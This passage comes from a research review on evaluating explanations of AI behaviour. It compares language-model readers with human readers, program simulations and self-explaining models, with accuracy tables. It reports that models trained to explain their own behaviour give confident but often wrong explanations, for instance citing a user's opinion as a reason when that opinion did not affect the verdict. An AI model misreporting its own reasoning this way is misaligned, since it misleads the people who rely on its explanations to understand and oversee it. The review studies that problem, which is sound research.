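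The last recommendation is probably the most important. Prior knowledge could not help readers in the human studies with invented aliens and meaningless inputs, or in answering Singh's questions about $x_0$ and $x_1$. But a language model tested on public film reviews may even have seen the same texts, with their labels, in training.

### The same explanation for weak and strong readers

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that an explanation can help one reader and mislead another. They used an AI agent to look for surprising behaviour by language models and test what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed max and min to *a* and *b*, the model misstated the range in only one of 30.

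The researchers then used thousands of such findings to train two language models to explain their own behaviour. Five other models acted as readers. They saw a conversation, with or without the trained model's explanation, and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

Explanations from before the training didn't change the readers' accuracy, while those from after it helped the weakest readers but made the strongest less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the trained models' explanations are specific and confident but often wrong. In a separate test, they asked the smaller of the two models why it had reached a verdict on a moral dispute. Its explanations cited the user's stated opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had affected the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

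The same explanations can make one reader's predictions more accurate and another's less accurate. Suppose following the explanations gives the right prediction 70% of the time. A reader who would otherwise be right 60% of the time gains ten percentage points by following them, while one who would be right 80% of the time loses ten. A positive score therefore depends as much on the reader as on the explanation, and a researcher who wants to know what people would gain has to choose a stand-in whose accuracy without the explanations is similar to theirs.

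Even readers with similar starting points can react differently. Three models predicted the effects of edits to Gemma's prompts, with or without a tool that describes a network's internal values in words. The scores below are the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Reader | Conversation only | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
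| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

The tool barely affected two of the readers and badly misled the third. Opus's average accuracy changed little, but with the tool it more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. As a result, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

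### Comparing machine scores with human ones

Chen, Johnson and colleagues made a direct comparison of machine and human scores in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). Their readers weren't language models but small programs, trained from scratch on the same kind of information that people would see. They used three tasks: predicting the output, saying whether the output would rise if one input rose, and telling whether a model's training data contained the planted age error from the study of data scientists. These are the results for the largest amounts of data they gave the programs:

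| Task | Display | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Output | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Output | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Direction of change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Direction of change | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Direction of change | Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Direction of change | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Planted error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Planted error | Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
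| Planted error | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Planted error | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The programs' scores are useless as estimates of people's scores, but large differences between displays appear in both. For both programs and people, LIME scores far higher than the other displays on the second task, and SHAP and the additive model score well above the other two on the third. Smaller differences don't match: on the second task, the program's scores put the bottom three displays in the opposite order to people's, though the differences between people's scores for those displays could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues recommend using such programs to choose which explanations to test on people, and advise against drawing conclusions from small differences.

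The program's lead over people on the first task, 18 points for every display, looks suspiciously large, and the two tests were different. The program saw an explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict, and LIME's weights can nearly reveal that output. The human scores come from Hase and Bansal, who avoided this problem. Those scores also appear to combine the forward and what-if tests on the income data rather than measure forward simulation alone.

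There is less evidence for language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* credits De Bona and colleagues with the first demonstration that a language model can reproduce the conclusions of a human study of explanations, but points out that they tested only one study, with two factors at two levels each. ConSim cites the same work to justify using language models in place of human readers, but concedes that it can't prove people would produce the same ranking.

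Hong and Roth compared individual answers and found that their machine judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as a person 60% of the time before seeing the explanation and 59% after. Two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. So a machine judge could match people's average gain while getting different questions right.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared how people and language models rated several kinds of explanation for recommendations. The two groups agreed on the rank of only one kind, the baseline. People preferred a kind whose claims about them could not have been accurate. Larger models came closer to people's ratings. The models also disagreed with each other much less than people did, so using a few models in place of people would understate how much people's ratings vary.

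People and language models may also differ in which of the simplest models in this report they find easier to predict. People working by hand did clearly better with trees than with regressions, whereas GPT-4o passed slightly more of Singh's questions about linear regression than about a small tree. The questions were too different for a fair comparison. Giving Slack's worksheets to a language model would allow a more direct one, and would take little work because the human answers already exist.

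All of these machine readers could look back at whatever they had learned from, so the tests reveal little about what people remember. ConSim withholds explanations of the new texts, but the concepts and examples remain in the prompt. Deleting the display from the prompt wouldn't imitate a person's memory, because a language model would retain nothing of it, while a person might still remember a weight or two. The simulated reader in the study of weights and trees gives each remembered item a strength that fades with time. Researchers could combine this kind of memory with a language model by showing the model only the items the memory still holds, then comparing its answers with those of people who took the same test with the display hidden.
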